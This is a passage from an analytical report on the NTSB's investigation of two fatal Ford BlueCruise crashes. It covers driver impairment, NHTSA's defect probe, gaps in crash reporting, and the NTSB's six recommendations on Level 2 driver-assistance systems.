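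Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, Ford's optional speed-limiting feature, could have slowed the car, but the NTSB inferred that it was off. The car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph, but the camera's reading takes priority, and the camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs. Even with the maximum tolerance of 20 mph above the limit, the feature would then have held the car to 65 mph, below the 71–72 mph it was traveling.

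This inference assumes that the camera read the signs, but the car does not record the limit it detects. If the camera missed them, the feature would have used the map's 55 mph limit and allowed up to 75 mph, so it could have been on. The telematics log gives some independent support for the NTSB's view. Before the work zone, the car was going about 78 mph with BlueCruise engaged. That is also above the 75 mph maximum, so the car could have reached it under a 55 mph limit only if the driver was pressing the accelerator.

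Turning the feature on might not have helped much. At 65 mph, the driver would have had at most 5.5 seconds to see the Elantra, half a second more than she had. According to the NTSB, 65 mph is also the speed above which Ford's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles. The feature would have made a real difference only if it had been on and set to a smaller tolerance.

### Alcohol, cannabis and the overdue rule

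The driver told police she had been drinking. A trooper noted that her breath smelled of alcohol and her eyes were bloodshot. At the hospital she refused a police blood draw, but staff had her blood tested as part of her care at 6:47 a.m., three and a half hours after the crash. The result was 0.126 grams of alcohol per deciliter of serum, the liquid part of blood.

Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided the hospital's serum result by 1.2 to get 0.105 grams per deciliter. It then added the alcohol the driver would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams per deciliter an hour, and estimated her level at the time of the crash as 0.14–0.19. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. The calculation assumes that she had absorbed all the alcohol by the time of the crash. If she hadn't, the true figure would be lower, and cannabis can delay absorption.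 The hospital test was also clinical, without the second test that a laboratory would run for legal purposes.

Police later had a blood sample tested under a warrant. It contained 0.078 grams of alcohol per deciliter and 7 nanograms per milliliter of THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. The available reports don't give the time of collection, so it is hard to infer her condition at 3:16 a.m. from either number. In an occasional user, that THC level may indicate use within the past several hours, but in a frequent user it can persist long after the effects have worn off. Pennsylvania law prohibits driving with any detectable amount of THC, so the result matters more legally than as evidence of impairment.

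BlueCruise had no way to detect that she was drunk. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021 had required a final rule by November 2024 mandating that all new passenger cars have technology to prevent impaired driving. NHTSA requested comments on possible requirements in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. In the schedule the NTSB cites, NHTSA expected to finish analyzing them by November 2026 and gave no date for a proposed or final rule.

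The NTSB had made a similar request in 2022, after a drunk driver caused a head-on collision in Avenal, California, that killed nine people. In recommendation H-22-22, it asked NHTSA to require new vehicles to have systems that detect alcohol impairment and can prevent or limit driving. These could use passive alcohol sensors, advanced driver monitoring or both. The NTSB rated NHTSA's response unacceptable in November 2023 and repeated the recommendation in its report on the Ford crashes.

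It also found that the missed deadline "continues to expose the public" to impaired drivers. In 2023, crashes involving at least one such driver killed 12,429 people in the US. The delay did not cause the Philadelphia crash, which happened eight months before the deadline. A rule for new cars also would not have covered a 2022 Mach-E.

### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the driver failed to respond to the stopped vehicles because of alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, likely from her phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It also found that her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, contributed to the crash, as did Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise, which allowed her to go that fast in a work zone.

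Impairment and speeding are well supported, but overreliance on BlueCruise is harder to establish than in San Antonio. Investigators could not interview the driver or learn how much experience she had with the car, which was registered to someone with the same surname. She had been in hands-free mode for less than 90 seconds. The telematics log also records her eyes off the road at three points shortly before that, when BlueCruise was not engaged and the car was going 77 mph. She may already have been distracted and speeding before BlueCruise was engaged, which then let her continue with her hands off the wheel.

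The agency named the car's failure to detect the obstacle as a contributing factor in San Antonio, where no sensor data survived, but not in Philadelphia, where the data show the failure directly. The Philadelphia driver's speed may explain the difference, since the car's systems would have had a better chance if she had been driving at the posted limit.

Pennsylvania State Police charged the driver with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, involuntary manslaughter and other offenses. The other offenses included tampering with evidence and prohibited text-based communications, according to NBC Philadelphia. 6abc's *Woman charged with fatal DUI crash on I-95 in Philadelphia* (2024) reports that police charged her on August 28, 2024, and that she turned herself in on September 3.

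Her lawyer said the defense was looking into the car's "self driving mode". IMPO's *Philadelphia Woman Driving Partially Automated Mustang Mach-E Charged After Deadly Crash* also quotes him pointing out that Pennsylvania law on such homicides requires "that the DUI caused the homicide". The uncertainty about when the Elantra came into view could matter to that argument, because it leaves open whether a sober driver at the same speed would also have hit the Elantra. On March 31, 2026, the day the NTSB adopted its report, Newsday (2026) reported that the case was still pending, with no trial date.

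## NHTSA's defect investigation and the changes the NTSB sought

While Pennsylvania was prosecuting the Philadelphia driver, NHTSA was investigating whether BlueCruise had a safety defect. The outcome matters most to people who already own a Mach-E, because a recall could cover existing cars, whereas the NTSB asked Ford to make changes only in new vehicles.

### The defect investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24012, on April 25, 2024, after Ford reported the two fatal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2024), the evaluation covered about 130,050 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024 and concerned how BlueCruise drives and how it monitors the driver.

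On January 17, 2025, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25001, and revised its estimate to 129,222 cars. By then it had also looked at other models, and Ford had told it that about 2.54 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles had partial automation. Most of them have Lane Centering Assist, a hands-on system that dates from model year 2019 and also relies on adaptive cruise control.

Across this larger group, NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) counts 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of problems without a crash. NHTSA singled out only six crashes in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Four involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, including the two fatal crashes, and two involved other Fords with Lane Centering Assist. NHTSA counted no injuries in the other two Mach-E crashes.

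NHTSA also saw a trend among the reports that didn't involve a crash, though it gives no number. Drivers wrote that the cruise control had unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow-moving vehicle, and that either they had to brake hard or the car's emergency braking activated.

Ford's decision to make the cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed would explain some of this. NHTSA puts the threshold at 62 mph and the NTSB puts it at 65. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers but Carmakers Push for More* reports that NHTSA's figure comes from Ford's answers. The rule applies only to stationary vehicles, so it does not explain the complaints about slow-moving ones.

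NHTSA wrote that BlueCruise's trouble detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the crashes and in several near misses, but this was not a finding of a defect. The engineering analysis was meant to examine these limitations further and whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits.

On June 18, NHTSA (2025) sent Ford 25 detailed requests and extended the investigation to 2025 Mach-Es. It defined the alleged defect as BlueCruise's failure "to avoid or mitigate a crash" with something in front of the car. By that definition, a Level 2 system can have the alleged defect even when it works as its maker intended. The outcome of the dispute will therefore probably depend on whether Ford's design is reasonable given how people actually use it, and many of the requests address that question. NHTSA asked for the engineering justification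 for the speed threshold, Ford's assessment of whether owners understand the system's limits, and any data on how quickly drivers react in hands-free and hands-on modes.

Ford answered on August 6, 2025, the deadline. It sent amended answers on September 2, including a crash report it had left out by mistake, according to a letter from the head of its safety office (Frascaroli, 2025). Much of what the public knows about the answers comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reviewed hundreds of pages without the redactions in the public versions.

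Those pages include Ford's prelaunch research. In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' rival system. A quarter wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back if it veered out of its lane, and 80% missed the first flashing-light warning to take the wheel. In 2019, Ford tested its own system, still in development, on a California highway. This time 60% misunderstood the steering, and 10% did not respond to the initial warnings when Ford simulated an event that required them to take over.

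Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and alert messages, and that nearly everyone in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. The misunderstandings the Journal describes were mostly about steering, so they are weak evidence of what owners expect when a stopped car is ahead. But they show that Ford knew before the launch that some drivers would miss a first warning.

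Confusion may not have caused the fatal crashes. The NTSB writes that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either. That is plausible for San Antonio, but for Philadelphia it is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's statement that it could not determine how much experience the driver had with the car.

According to the Journal, Ford told NHTSA that the San Antonio driver had ignored warnings for 30 seconds before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver for nearly as long. The NTSB's published data don't support this. The San Antonio driver got two separate alerts and looked up after each, and the Philadelphia driver's eyes were back on the road 3 seconds after her alert. The difference could matter in a defect investigation, because ignoring half a minute of escalating alarms is plainly misuse, whereas these two drivers responded as the software required and then still didn't watch the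 road.

On March 31, 2026, NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending, Shepardson reported for Reuters. He does not name them, but the engineering analysis is presumably one. He also mentions that Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot, a precedent for recalling a Level 2 system.

### Crashes that carmakers don't hear about

NHTSA gets reports of such crashes mainly through its 2021 Standing General Order. Manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, deployed an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. In early 2024, Ford had one day to report a fatal crash. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had until the fifth day. Both periods begin only when the manufacturer learns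 of the crash.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it. The Philadelphia car had automatically called 911 and sent crash data to Ford, but according to the NTSB, those data did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Another of Ford's telematics programs logs BlueCruise use, but Ford did not design it to detect crashes, and it does not transmit whether the airbags deployed.

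Ford filed 35 reports under the order from July 2021 through December 2025. In 16 cases, it learned of the crash from the driver or the driver's representative. The database lists telematics as the source for two others, but one of those crashes happened while Ford was testing a system in development, and the driver reported the other, according to its description. The source is unknown for 11 more. The reports therefore include no clear case of a customer's car alerting Ford to a reportable crash.

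Tesla filed 2,439 reports over the same period, about 85% of the reports from all manufacturers, and listed telematics as the source for 83% of them. The NTSB infers that crashes involving other makes are going unreported. This inference is persuasive because more than half of the model-year 2023 vehicles from nine major carmakers other than Tesla had Level 2 capability, yet most manufacturers in the database had reported no more than a few dozen crashes in four and a half years.

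Automatic crash data can't explain the whole difference, though. Excluding all the reports that Tesla attributed to telematics would still leave it with about 415, nearly 12 times Ford's total. The remaining difference could reflect how many Teslas have the system, how much their owners use it, how well it works, or all of these. The counts are not adjusted for miles driven with the automation on, so they can't show which company's system is safer.

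A crash report does not establish what caused the crash. After a 2025 F-150 rolled over in Toledo, Ohio, Ford's initial report relayed a passenger's account that BlueCruise would not turn off. Ford later told NHTSA that the truck's data showed the driver had switched off the cruise control and fully pressed the accelerator, according to the Journal.

### The six recommendations

On April 14, the NTSB (2026) sent out its six new recommendations, which are not binding, and requested replies within 90 days, or by mid-July.

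| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB wants |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Comprehensive guidelines for manufacturers on designing Level 2 systems |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | A rule that new Level 2 cars automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | A rule that event data recorders in new Level 2 cars also record data about the automation |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | A rule that new Level 2 cars have driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, can tell looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize looking away |
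| H-26-5 | Ford | Driver monitoring with those same abilities in its new vehicles |
| H-26-6 | Ford | In new vehicles, automatic emergency braking that stays on during BlueCruise, and suitable limits on how far Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control can exceed the speed limit |

The case for automatic notification is based on how Ford learned of the two crashes. The case for recording is partly that the San Antonio module saved nothing, and partly that without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on in either car.

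The NTSB first asked for recorders to capture data on automation in 2017, after the fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. In December 2024, NHTSA lengthened the period that recorders must cover from 5 to 20 seconds, but it did not add a requirement for automation data. It had planned to seek comments on adding one but dropped the plan in 2025. European rules already require recorders in new passenger cars to log the status of crash-avoidance systems.

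The NTSB's minimum list may be too short. It includes whether the system was available and on, what alerts the driver received, and any system faults, but it omits what the sensors detected, which is the biggest gap in the San Antonio evidence. A system that misses a stopped car might not log a fault, since it may be working as designed. NHTSA could add sensor data to the list, but the NTSB did not specifically recommend it.

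The NTSB has changed its approach to driver monitoring. In 2020, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards together, which NHTSA would then make mandatory. NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write the standards itself. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to issue a requirement without first developing standards with SAE. The glance pattern in San Antonio and the phone test after the Philadelphia crash are the NTSB's main evidence that the current technology, left to manufacturers, has gaps.

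In its broadest recommendation, the NTSB asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems. The department's published policies on automated vehicles cover only higher levels of automation, so each manufacturer decides how fast a car may go while using its Level 2 system and which safety features must stay on with it. The guidelines would be voluntary, but the NTSB points out that the industry came to accept NHTSA's voluntary guidelines on in-car screens.

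The guidelines would also cover ways to keep drivers engaged other than alarms. One is shared steering, in which the driver can make small corrections without switching the system off. The NTSB cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that such systems hold the lane less precisely but keep drivers more engaged. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. If the NTSB is right that designing for engagement is better than warning against inattention, hands-free driving has a drawback, because it rules out one of the more promising ways to keep drivers engaged.

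Of the two recommendations to Ford, the one on braking and speed is less closely related to the crashes. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, so preventing drivers from turning it off would not have changed either outcome. The NTSB gave a more general reason, that drivers are more likely to be inattentive when the car is steering and so should not be able to turn off a safety feature then.

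The NTSB faulted Ford for not requiring Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control to be on during BlueCruise, and inferred that it was off in the Philadelphia crash. But in H-26-6, the agency asked only that the feature use "appropriate speed tolerances". Ford could meet that request and still let drivers leave the feature off, in which case the tolerances would have no effect.

Both recommendations to Ford are limited to new vehicles, so they would not affect the roughly 129,000 Mach-Es in NHTSA's investigation. Some of the changes appear to involve software, such as adjusting how long a driver must look at the road before the alert timer resets. Others may need new hardware, since the camera on the steering column can't see a phone held above the wheel. If NHTSA pursues a recall, it could require changes to the older cars.

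### Whether Level 2 automation prevents crashes

The case for stricter rules would be weaker if Level 2 systems clearly prevented crashes. There is good evidence that more basic features do. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, her speech at the March 2026 meeting, NTSB chair Homendy cited an IIHS finding that rear-end crashes fell by 50% among vehicles with both collision warning and automatic emergency braking. But a Mach-E has those features whether or not BlueCruise is on, so evidence for Level 2 systems would have to show that automated steering and cruise control prevent additional crashes.

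The IIHS study that found no such benefit compared crash rates while controlling for factors such as headlight ratings and visibility. It covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017, all older than BlueCruise. The result is a good reason to doubt general claims that Level 2 automation makes driving safer, but the study did not evaluate BlueCruise, nor does it show that automation made the cars it covered more dangerous.

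Research on driver behavior is more worrying. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025) that the NTSB cites, drivers using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Homendy described a 2024 study by the IIHS and MIT in which drivers learned the sequence of the alerts and worked out when they could do other things, much as the San Antonio driver seems to have done. She told the meeting that she uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids lane centering because "I will get distracted."

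These studies measure attention rather than crashes. A distracted driver with automated steering might still crash less than an equally distracted driver without it, but the automation also seems to make drivers more willing to be distracted. Nobody has good data on the net effect for hands-free systems.

Ford told the Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but inattention is most of the problem. The company also cites BlueCruise's mileage, which Dnistran reports passed one billion hands-free miles in the fall of 2026. That total means little without a complete count of crashes and a comparison with ordinary driving on the same highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. NHTSA has asked Ford for its mileage by version, so it may have the mileage data it needs, but a complete crash count depends on closing the reporting gap.

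### Ford's reply

In a statement quoted in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford thanked the NTSB for an investigation that "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." Ford called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration."

The remark about alcohol conflates the two crashes. The Ford driver in Philadelphia had been drinking, but in San Antonio the man in the stopped Honda had. His drinking may explain why he was in the lane, but it does not explain why the Ford driver failed to see him.

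The first claim is defensible if it means that nothing in BlueCruise broke and caused a crash. Even then, it leaves out that the San Antonio car's BlueCruise module saved no data. The NTSB also called several of Ford's design choices "deficiencies" and named the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio. NHTSA decides whether any of this amounts to a defect in the legal sense.

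The NTSB praised BlueCruise's gaze camera and the software that confines hands-free driving to approved highways. After the Williston crash, it had asked other carmakers for a similar restriction instead of trusting drivers to stay on suitable roads. The NTSB also praised BlueCruise for letting drivers adjust the steering without turning the system off, though neither driver was doing so just before crashing.

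Homendy said that the crashes would still have happened with the updated version of BlueCruise, according to Shepardson, who does not specify the version or Homendy's reasoning. Her statement is compatible with Ford's: if nothing broke, and a newer version would have done no better, then the weakness lies in what Ford designed the system to do. Ford says much the same about the limits of the technology, but it denies that its cruise-control design contributed to either crash. It told the Journal that humans and automated systems alike may not have time to respond to an unlit vehicle at night at highway speed.

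That defense fits Philadelphia better than San Antonio, where the Honda was within the driver's line of sight for at least 5 seconds and probably had some lights on. NHTSA has also publicly put the duty on drivers. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told a conference in January 2026 that today's products are "driver assistance systems: you're driving." After the NTSB's meeting, the agency said only that it would review the recommendations.

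Meanwhile, Ford has kept adding features to BlueCruise. Version 1.4 recently began allowing hands-free driving while towing on the 2027 F-150, Dnistran reports. Ford also told the Journal that it wants to introduce an "eyes-off" system for highways as soon as 2028, which would let people do other things while the car drives. Because the driver might not be watching the road, the system would have to reliably detect a vehicle stopped in the lane, at highway speed and at night, early enough to stop.
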